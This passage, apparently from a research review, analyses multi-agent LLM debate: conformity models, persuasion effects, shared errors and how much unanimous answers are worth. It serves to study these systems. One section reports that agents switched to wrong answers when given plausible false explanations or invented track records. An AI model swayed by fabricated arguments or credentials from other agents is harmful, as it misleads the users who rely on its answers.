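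Suppose three agents discuss the keystroke question, and each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer, (b), and 2 for the wrong answer (c). Their belief in (b) is 3/5, or 60%. If two of them answer (b) and one answers (c), each agent's counts become 5 and 3, and its belief in (b) rises to 5/8. These are the possible outcomes of one round:

| Agents that answer (b) | Probability | New belief in (b) |
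|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that under this rule an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A discussion can raise or lower that belief, but on average the agents become no more accurate.

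The theorem is about the average agent, so the accuracy of the team's vote can still change. In this example, the three agents' vote is right slightly less often after they read one another's answers, falling from 64.8% to 64.2% of the time, because an unlucky set of first answers now misleads all three at once.

The martingale result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound calculation has no more influence than a careless one, and a reliable agent no more than an unreliable one. The second is that the agents an agent reads have the same average belief as that agent. This holds for copies of one model that all read one another, but not for a weak model reading strong ones, which should improve. Choi and colleagues have a more general version for unequal agents, in which a measure of the whole team's belief is the martingale.

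The average accuracy of five copies of a language model also stayed almost flat from round to round. This is only weak evidence for the theoretical model, because agents that carefully weighed every argument would produce the same flat line if their corrections and new errors canceled out. The theorem also doesn't describe ReConcile's results on StrategyQA, where each of the three agents gained between three and six points.

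### When corrections outnumber new errors

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a model without beliefs. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, the rate of correction, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, the rate of corruption. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected share after the round is

p′ = p + (1 − p)a − pb

Discussion lowers accuracy if p is above the threshold

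p* = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Teams that start at 60% gain 12 points from corrections and lose 6 to corruption, so they reach 66%. Teams that start at 90% gain 3 points and lose 9, so they fall to 84%. Each round multiplies the distance from the threshold by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 here, so both teams approach 75%.

Discussion can lower the accuracy of good agents even if they are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because they start with far more right answers than wrong ones. This may be one reason the same procedure helps on a hard benchmark and hurts on an easy one.

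The two models agree when agents copy one another at random. Suppose a share p of the team is right and each agent copies the answer of a random member with probability c. A wrong agent then becomes right with probability a = cp, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b = c(1 − p). The threshold a/(a + b) equals p, so accuracy stays where it started, as in the martingale. For accuracy to rise, wrong agents must be more likely to copy a right answer they encounter than right agents are to copy a wrong one.

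Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula assumes that a and b stay constant no matter how many other agents are right, but real agents don't behave this way. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-4o agent the answers of four peers and controlled how many were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one right, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An agent that copied a peer at random would have scored 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%.

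GPT-4o therefore made existing majorities larger, although it leaned toward the right answer when its peers were evenly split. If most agents behave like this, discussion mainly moves them toward the answer that already has the most support, which a vote would pick without any discussion.

### Echo chambers

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain why majorities might have so much influence. In their model, an agent infers a hidden concept θ behind the question, such as the right or wrong way to count keystrokes, and its response depends only on that concept and the agent's own parameters. If x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the previous responses, the probability of a new response z is proportional to

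Σ_θ P(z | θ) · P(θ) · P(x | θ) · Πⱼ P(zⱼ | θ)

The last term is a product with one factor for each response the agent reads. Suppose the keystroke question alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for the right way of counting, so that an agent working alone would be 75% sure of it. Suppose also that each mistaken response is twice as likely under the wrong way of counting as under the right one. The odds fall to 3 to 2 after one mistaken response, 3 to 4 after two, and 3 to 8 after three, so the agent favours the wrong way from the second response onward.

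Multiplying like this would be reasonable if the responses were independent evidence. But when copies of one model share a misconception, their agreement provides little more evidence than one response, and different models also share many errors.

Estornell and Liu prove that in a very large team of identical agents, the most likely concept almost never changes from one round to the next. They also prove that if enough responses convey the same concept, those responses outweigh the others and even the question. Both results are limits for very many agents or responses, so they don't establish what happens in a team of three. But in a test with eleven previous responses, agents were more likely to give an answer when more of those responses contained it. Estornell and Liu also prove that a team's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception.

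### Corrections in real discussions

Transcripts show that discussion often corrects a wrong majority vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they began with, and same-model teams overturned 42.9%. Across all agent-problem pairs in the same study, agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% and from right to wrong in 4.0%.

The 7.6% and 4.0% are shares of all answers, so they aren't a and b. If about 80% of the first answers were right, the average for a single call in that study, the correction rate was 38% (7.6/20) and the corruption rate was 5% (4/80). The threshold would then be about 88%. Discussion should therefore have helped most of the small models on these tasks, and it did help compared with a single answer.

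Yet a vote with the same number of calls did just as well, because many wrong majorities arise by chance, and additional independent answers also correct those. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly. Three answers have a wrong majority 35.2% of the time. If the model answers six more times, the vote over all nine overturns 49% of these wrong majorities without any discussion. It also overturns 13% of the correct ones, but overall accuracy still rises from 64.8% to 73.3%. A high rate of overturned majorities therefore doesn't prove that discussion does something a larger vote can't.

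Luck may also explain part of the difference between mixed and same-model teams. When most copies of one model give a wrong answer, the model probably tends to get that question wrong. In a mixed team, two weak members may have outvoted a strong one that had the right answer, which makes the mistake easier to correct.

### Weaker agents

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found the opposite balance. Among agents that changed between right and wrong, more went from right to wrong. They tested ten three-agent teams of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B, on 100 questions per benchmark with five random seeds. These are the changes from the round 0 vote to the vote after two rounds of discussion, in percentage points:

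| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Replacing one Llama with Mistral roughly doubled the loss in accuracy, even though Llama, the stronger model, still had the majority. On CommonsenseQA, all ten teams did worse after discussion. The team with one of each model improved on the other two benchmarks, so a weak member doesn't always do harm. Before discussion (round 0), that team's vote scored 57.8% on MMLU, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini alone. Discussion recovered only part of the difference.

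Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it, which again suggests that the number of supporters matters. This also explains how a weak agent can harm a strong one without being persuasive, since its wrong answer leaves the strong agent with one fewer supporter.

The conflict with *Beyond Symmetric Agents* probably has several causes. That study used mostly newer models. It also scored the last answer in each response, because agents often quote another agent's answer before giving their own. A program that scores the first answer it finds can record that an agent changed its answer when it didn't.

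### Changing an answer alone

An agent may also change its answer just because it gets a second attempt. To separate this from the influence of other agents, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: without reading any other answers, after reading only the other copies' answers, and after reading both their answers and their reasoning.

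The copies changed 37% of their 5,200 answers without reading anything from one another. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, they changed 29.3% to another copy's answer when they read only the others' answers. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Of these changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The 37% figure depends on the model; the same test gave 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when simply asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Without a control of this kind, researchers can easily mistake instability for persuasion.

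Reasons ought to help agents distinguish good answers from bad ones. Hao and colleagues compared how often wrong agents adopted an available right answer with how often right agents adopted a wrong one, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer:

| What the agent read | Wrong agents that adopted a right answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33.1% | 24.4% |
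| Answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% |

The right answer had an advantage whether or not agents read their peers' reasoning. Reading the reasoning didn't increase that advantage, because it made agents seven or eight percentage points more likely to change in either direction. Discussion is also limited because a wrong agent needs a peer with the right answer to learn from. Among the wrong agents that kept their answers when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no such peer, and only 11% had a majority of right peers.

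Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the other models' reasoning corrected 107 of the team's voted answers and spoiled another 107. It therefore left the team's accuracy unchanged while using 57% more tokens.

### What makes a response persuasive

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among three copies of the same model, which was Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Whenever an agent changed its answer, they went back to the point where it had read the other responses but had not yet written any reasoning, and made it choose an option immediately.

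With Qwen, this immediate choice matched the agent's eventual new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when an agent changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The two rates were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. For Qwen, inserting neutral filler text before the choice hardly affected the difference, but inserting reasoning about an unrelated question nearly eliminated it.

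In many cases, the explanation an agent writes after reading the others supports a choice it was already going to make. That choice may still be a considered one, because the prompt contains complete arguments and a reader can recognise a correct calculation without redoing it. But the new explanation is not an independent check, and the next agent that reads it may treat it as one.

Batra and colleagues also removed parts of the responses and measured the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own earlier one. For Qwen, reading only the peer's answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, while reading only the reasoning, without the final answer line, multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning usually makes the answer obvious, so some of its effect may still come from the answer.

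Agents also favoured responses labelled as their own. Labelling a peer's response this way, without changing its wording, multiplied the odds that the agent would give the same answer by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. ReConcile's template groups the solutions without naming their authors, so it probably weakens this preference, which should make agents easier to correct but also easier to mislead.

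In another test, the prompt described the author of a response. Changing the author from a member of the public to a tenured professor multiplied the odds of persuasion by 1.1 for Qwen, 1.0 for Llama and 2.2 for Gemma. Changing a poor track record to a strong one had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7. For all three models, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than an author with no description. It is sensible to give track record more weight than title, but the descriptions were invented, so a false track record would presumably persuade the models as well as a true one.

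Plausible reasons for wrong answers are persuasive as well. Hao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write material in support of wrong answers and gave it to agents whose prompts contained the right answer as their earlier one. These are the percentages that adopted the wrong answer:

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
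| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but false explanation | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The questions were selected because GPT-4o had seemed likely to change its answers to them, so its percentages are much higher than they would be in an ordinary discussion and can't be fairly compared with those of the other two models. But within each column, a false explanation was far more effective than a bare answer. ReConcile's convincing samples can't reveal this weakness because they all support right answers.

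### How many rounds

Most of the benefit of discussion comes from the first exchange. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* varied the number of exchanges for ten mixed teams, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Exchanges after round 0 | All four tasks | Arithmetic | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 79.2 |
| 1 | 87.2 | 98.3 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 99.2 | 79.6 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 99.2 | 79.7 |
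| 4 | 87.0 | 99.2 | 78.6 |

The first exchange provided 2.6 of the 2.9 points that the teams ever gained. On CommonsenseQA, teams did slightly worse after four exchanges than with none. Teams of only weak models gained most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but then lost some of that gain.

In the constant-rate model, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 would close only 40% of the distance to the threshold in the first exchange. Real agents move faster and then stop, probably because they mostly agree by then and have little new to read. The later changes may also be worse. Wynn and colleagues found that agents that had kept a correct answer through the first round of discussion were more likely to give it up in the second.

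One exchange is therefore a sensible default. ReConcile gained another two points from a second exchange, so a user with enough labelled questions could test whether a second is worth running, but there is little reason to try a fourth.

### Keeping answers that match the majority

Choi and colleagues model discussion as a martingale, meaning that it doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. They tried to change this by protecting answers that were probably right. Under one rule, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it. Under another, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers again. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, ordinary discussion averaged about 71% accuracy over seven benchmarks. The first rule raised this to 75.2% and the second to 75.8%, but a majority vote on the agents' initial answers,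 before any discussion, scored 76.9%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the two arithmetic benchmarks, where ordinary discussion had greatly reduced accuracy. On the other five benchmarks, discussion averaged 69.1%, discussion with the first rule 69.3%, and the vote 69.1%. A rule that pulls agents toward the majority mostly gives the same result as voting, but uses much more computation.

To see how much better the agents could do, Choi and colleagues also used the answer key to lock in each agent's answer as soon as it was right. This method scored 82.9%, six points above the vote, but that overstates what is possible because the method locks in lucky guesses too.

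### Giving more room to disagreement

Other remedies try to weaken the majority's influence. Estornell and Liu keep only the responses that differ most from one another, drop those least relevant to the question, and have a model find and correct misconceptions in the rest. Across 28 combinations of team and benchmark, the three changes together scored an average of four points higher than ordinary discussion, though some made results worse when used alone. Estornell and Liu don't compare their method with a vote over the first answers, and the corrections need many extra model calls.

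Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, use a simpler filter. Before each round, a language model reads all the responses and the majority answer and picks the responses that disagree most with the majority and with one another. The agents then receive these responses unchanged. If two agents answered (c) and one answered (b), the agents that answered (c) would read only the argument for (b). The prompts also include the majority answer and a measure of uncertainty based on token probabilities. Average accuracies over six benchmarks, in percent, were:

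| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 52.9 | 54.3 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| With uncertainty in the prompt | 51.5 | 54.6 | 73.3 | 69.4 |
| With the majority answer in the prompt | 54.1 | 57.3 | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| With both and the filter | 55.9 | 64.0 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Majority vote | 49.9 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 68.5 |

The full method beat the vote with all four models, by about three points on average, which makes it more promising than the rules that protect the majority. But it uses extra calls for the filter, so a fair comparison would give the vote the same number of calls. For Qwen2.5-3B, much of the improvement over ordinary discussion again came from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 79.7%.

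Oddly, strengthening the majority and weakening it both help. One explanation is that ordinary discussion among small models turns so many correct calculations wrong that almost any restraint on it helps. Under both kinds of remedy, an agent with a good answer has to reconsider it less often.

Giving the agents different personalities is a less successful way to create disagreement. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested this with prompts that assigned each copy a distinct style of reasoning, and average accuracy after discussion fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy even more than three very different ones, so most of the harm seems to come from playing a role at all.

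### Sharing confidence

Confidence could help if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. In the counting model, suppose each right answer adds 1.5 to the agent's counts and each wrong answer adds 1. The expected belief in (b) then rises from 60% to 63.5% in one round, so the belief is no longer a martingale. If agents are equally confident in right and wrong answers, both add the same amount and the advantage disappears.

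The measured effects are small. ReConcile scored 1.3 points lower when its agents didn't state their confidence, a difference well within the noise. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, adding uncertainty to the prompt changed the average by between −1.4 and +1.1 points, depending on the model. Neither system gave its agents calibrated confidence. ReConcile recalibrates the confidence scores only for the vote, and raw token probabilities may not match how often a model is right.

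A better option might be to tell agents how often each model has been right on similar labelled questions. Batra and colleagues' results suggest that agents would respond to this information. But their experiment used invented track records, so it can't show whether the team's answers would improve.

### Instructions, training and outside checks

Telling agents to care about being right doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning right answers. When Wynn and colleagues promised each agent a payoff for a correct answer, agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. For the fifth of answers most likely to change under peer influence, Hao and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged independence. The prompt reduced harmful changes by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

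The same prompt worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to give it only to agents that were already right. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points among those most at risk. Resisting influence helps only agents whose answers are correct, and agents usually can't tell whether theirs are.

Training might teach models to judge one another's answers better. Wynn and colleagues mention two projects from 2025 that trained some agents to propose answers and others to criticise them, and report that this can beat discussion without such training on reasoning benchmarks. The trained message selector from the previous section also improved results slightly. A user could instead train a single model on the same labelled questions and take a vote over its answers.

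When answers can be checked, as with programs that have tests, the team can require every change to pass an outside check. Suppose discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, so that it raises accuracy only when agents start below 75%. If the check accepts 90% of the corrections and 10% of the harmful changes, those rates become 27% and 1%, and the threshold rises to 96%. A weaker check can also be enough. For agents that start at 90% accuracy, discussion still helps if the check accepts 90% of the corrections and fewer than 30% of the harmful changes. A vote could use the same check to discard wrong answers.

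## Judging what an agreement is worth

A team of agents gives its user an answer and a count of how many agents support it. Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. How much trust it deserves depends on how often the agents fail on the same questions and whether they had read one another's answers before they agreed.

### What three matching answers are worth

Suppose three models are each right on 80% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. So they agree on 52% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 51.2/52 = 98.5% of the time.

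Now suppose all three models share a gap in their knowledge that makes them fail on the same 10% of questions, and their errors on the rest are independent. To be right on 80% overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the other questions. All three are then right on 0.9 × 0.889³ = 63.2% of questions and wrong on 10.1%. Each model is as accurate as before, but the error rate of their unanimous answers has risen from 1.5% to 14%.

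Adding models doesn't solve this. If five models made independent errors, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time. With the shared gap, it would be right only 83% of the time, which is lower than with three models, because the two extra models' random mistakes break up some correct agreements while all five still agree on the wrong answer to every question in the gap. With three models, the shared gap even makes a two-to-one majority slightly more trustworthy than a unanimous answer. The majority is right 89% of the time, since the models split only on questions outside the gap. Real models don't have such a sharp boundary between the questions they all fail and the rest. If difficulty instead varies gradually, following a beta distribution with the same pairwise correlation (0.44), a unanimous answer from three models is right about 90% of the time.

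Questions with more options are safer, because models that are all wrong may still disagree. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives the share of questions on which M models all settle on the same wrong answer as

wrong unanimity = sᴹ · E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

where p is the chance that a model gets a particular question right, E averages over questions, and s is the chance that a model in error picks the most tempting wrong answer. On yes/no questions, s is 1. If s is 0.8, three models that all fail agree on the tempting answer only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, and the 90% in the last example becomes 94%.

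### How often unanimous answers are right

Liu tested four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5), which answered independently and never discussed anything. These are the results for three of the benchmarks, with some of the shares worked out from Liu's other figures:

| Benchmark | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right | Unanimous errors |
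|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 2 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13% | 76.9% | 6 of 198 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70.2% | 143 of 1,000 |

Answers were right more often when the models agreed. On GPQA-Diamond, the team's vote was right on 37% of all questions, compared with 77% of those where all four models agreed. The same was true of programs, which Liu counted as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Programs passed separate tests 95% of the time when the models were unanimous, compared with 53% when they were split.

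The two lower rows are less certain than they seem. The GPQA-Diamond figure is based on only 26 unanimous answers. The vote's 37% is also strangely low, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on 48 questions from the same benchmark. Liu's program may have cut off or misread some answers, which could make the models look less reliable or less unanimous than they are.

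Some of the errors are certainly real, though. Liu inspected the unanimous mistakes on GPQA-Diamond and found that the models had typically all applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 14 of them and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those 14, about twice as many as their general preferences for particular options would explain. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models failed on six of the 46, but a few of these questions may have a faulty answer key.

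Newer models still repeat their mistakes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented multiple-choice questions with the options in eight orders. GPT-6.1-sol picked the same option every time on 81% of the questions, and 78.5% of those answers were right. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a recent DeepSeek model, the figures were between 79% and 81%. This test measures one model's agreement with itself, so a mixed team might do better.

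A strict grading program can also count correct unanimous answers as errors. On 35 of 1,300 mathematics questions in *Pause and Reflect* (2026), one model gave the same answer all sixteen times and the grader rejected it. At least 24 of these answers were correct but written in a different form, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25. The rate of unanimous errors was therefore at most 0.8%, not 2.7%. Reading the rejected answers before counting them as errors helps avoid this overestimate.

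### Agreement after a discussion

All of these agreements were between independent answers. After a discussion, agents may agree because one found the right argument or because they copied one another, and the final count looks the same in both cases.

Besides studying persuasion, Batra and colleagues measured how three rounds of discussion change a group, compared with three rounds in which the copies revise alone.

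| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by discussion over the round 0 vote (points) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity added by discussion, compared with revising alone (points) | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Split groups that adopted the initial majority's answer, if they became unanimous | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Discussion made the three teams slightly more accurate, although Llama's gain could be due to chance. It also made all three more likely to be unanimously wrong. The Llama copies gave a unanimous wrong answer on 11.8% of questions when they revised alone and 19.2% when they discussed.

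Part of the increase in unanimous wrong answers is unavoidable. Groups that began with a two-to-one split became unanimous more than twice as often with discussion as without it, so unanimous right answers must have become more common too. A fairer measure is the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. In a longer run of twelve rounds, Qwen's copies agreed on 99.3% of questions with discussion and were unanimously wrong on 13.7%. Without discussion, they agreed on 83.6% and were unanimously wrong on 8.8%. So roughly 14% of the unanimous answers were wrong with discussion and 11% without, a smaller gap than the one between the raw rates.

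The larger problem is that unanimity stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After three rounds of discussion, Qwen's team was right on 89.2% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%. Even if all its right answers were unanimous, at most 90% of its unanimous answers were right, which is barely above its overall accuracy. For Llama's team, the same calculation gives at most 80%, compared with an overall accuracy of 78%. ReConcile has this problem too. Its agents had almost fully converged on StrategyQA by round 3, but the team was still wrong on about a fifth of the questions.

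Batra and colleagues also calculated the effective number of voters on questions that the copies had initially disagreed about. After twelve rounds of discussion, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, while three agents that revised alone were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10. Whatever the reason for their agreement, the three final answers after discussion provide about as much evidence as one. This doesn't by itself mean that the discussion did harm, because agents will also end up right or wrong together if one finds a correct proof and the others accept it.

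When a split group became unanimous, it settled on the answer that two of its three members had started with 73% to 83% of the time, as the table shows. These rates are less striking than they seem, because agents that copied a random member until they all agreed would end on the majority's answer 67% of the time. It matters more that when the majority started out wrong, Qwen's and Llama's groups ended up unanimous on its answer 76% of the time with discussion, compared with 54% and 43% without it.

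These results come from copies of three small models that followed one procedure. ReConcile's mixed teams may keep more independence, but Batra and colleagues didn't test that. Their questions also include moral judgements and requests that a model should refuse, so some "wrong" answers depart from an assigned label but aren't factual errors.

### Larger groups

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied what happens when many copies of a model repeatedly influence one another. Each copy, or agent, has a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, which Dhayalkar reads from the model's token probabilities. In each exchange, an agent receives one other agent's degree of belief and revises its own. Some of the claims are common myths, for example that goldfish have a three-second memory.

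Dhayalkar measured how eight language models with up to nine billion parameters update their belief in a claim after an exchange, and used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. In ordinary averaging, two agents with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.5 would both move towards 0.4, and the group's mean would stay the same. Several of the models instead tended to drift upwards. If each exchange adds 0.02 to the mean belief, a group that starts at 0.4 reaches 0.9 after 25 exchanges, whether or not the claim is true. For four of the models, the simulated groups usually ended up believing false claims. The way the agents were connected made almost no difference.

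The large groups were simulated, but groups of twelve real agents behaved similarly. Their average belief in false claims ended at 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, but only 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. So whether discussion leads a group to believe false claims depends on the model.

The experiment differs greatly from ReConcile. Dhayalkar assigned the agents' starting beliefs rather than using the model's own. The agents exchanged a number in a short message, with no argument that could expose a mistake, and the runs with real agents used only two false claims. Probably the most useful lesson is that a user can test a model before using it in a group, by giving it some known falsehoods along with another agent's opinion and checking which way its belief moves.

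### Disagreement as a warning

If agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, disagreement may be better evidence that it is wrong. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, used it to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model invents. They collect about forty answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy

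H = −Σ P(c) · log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. H is 0 if all the answers agree and grows as they spread out.

Suppose one model gives the same made-up date in all forty answers. The entropy H is 0, so the date looks certain. If twenty of the forty answers come from a second model that gives a different date, H rises to 0.69, which warns the user that the date may be wrong. H stays at 0 only if the second model gives the same made-up date.

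Till and colleagues formed teams from fifteen open models and compared them with single models that gave the same total number of answers. The hard baseline is the team's best model, which a user would have to identify in advance. The standard baseline is the median member, and the worst-case baseline is the weakest. They measured detection of wrong answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

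| Baseline | Average improvement in AUROC | Teams that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | 1.8% | 92% |
| Median member | 5.6% | 100% |
| Weakest member | 18.8% | 100% |

These are relative improvements for 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models. Adding other models helps a user a good deal, but only a little if they already know which model is best. Among teams whose members were similar in strength but not necessarily strong, only 68% detected errors better than their best member, because weak models often disagree with correct answers.

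The test's questions are multiple-choice or mathematical, and every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, so despite the title, it doesn't cover invented facts in free text. But a second model also helped in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), where its disagreement was usually a better guide to which answers to withhold than the first model's own uncertainty.

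Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) propose a way to detect some of these errors without an answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, since one of the claims is false.

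The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent and look like those of two models that are right. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. Among the fifteen open models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. The check therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and a low count doesn't prove that the models are right.

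Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether models from different families are safer to pair. In tests using readings of the models' internal activity, such pairs had less correlated errors (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9% compared with 9.8%). The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

### Agreement on medical questions

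Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that takes eight answers to medical questions from one small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence, adds it to the prompt and asks again, until all eight answers agree or it reaches the limit of eight rounds.

On MedQA, the eight answers agreed immediately on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions, 79% of the immediately unanimous answers were wrong. Whether an immediately unanimous answer is probably right therefore depends on the set of questions.

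Agreements that took longer were less reliable. When the system first reached agreement in round four, its answer was wrong 58% of the time. A late agreement therefore deserves less trust than an early one, though this doesn't show that the extra rounds caused the errors, because harder questions take longer to settle.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting which final answers were right. Agreement at the end had an AUROC of 0.51 on MedQA, barely better than guessing, because the system normally stops only once all the answers agree. Agreement in the first round had an AUROC of 0.68, and a score that combined 34 features of the whole process reached 0.70. First-round agreement, which takes no extra effort to record, therefore provided nearly all of the useful information.

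When the first answers are unanimous, there is no disagreement to help judge whether they are right. For these questions, Wang and colleagues had the model search for evidence against its answer and then answer eight more times with that evidence in the prompt. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the questions the model had first answered wrongly and 3% to 6% of those it had answered correctly. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. Asking a model whether it is sure may therefore be useless without giving it new information.

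However, the test misses most errors. A version with neutral instructions changed 12% of the wrong answers on MedQA (about 12 of 100) and 3.6% of the right ones (about 23 of 646). A change of answer was a good reason to consult a doctor, but 88 of the 100 wrong answers did not change.

Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and used both to choose which unanimous answers to withhold. This lowered the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%, but the system answered only 55% of the unanimous questions and left the rest to a clinician. The study also used repeated answers from one model, so a team of different models might have made fewer unanimous errors to begin with.

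*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study in education, did use different models. Three models read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions and classified the student's mistake in each. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the final human labels. Two human raters had initially agreed at about 0.59, so the task was ambiguous and the models were not obviously worse than one person. But someone who saw only the agreement between models would have thought their labels much more reliable than they were.

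### Products that show agreement

Some companies now show users where models agree. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced Model Council in February 2026. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council Aims to Fix the Model Choice Problem*, the tool sends a question to three models at once, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Another model then reads their responses, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes one answer that shows where they agreed and differed.

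Researcher, the tool in Microsoft Copilot that writes research reports, has a feature with the same name. Microsoft says a GPT agent and a Claude agent investigate the same question separately. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each adds that the other doesn't.

Both products compare independent responses, so their results are closer to a round 0 split than to the consensus at the end of a discussion. Agreement between independent responses is the more informative kind. Microsoft's version also keeps the original reports, so users can check whether the summary describes them correctly.

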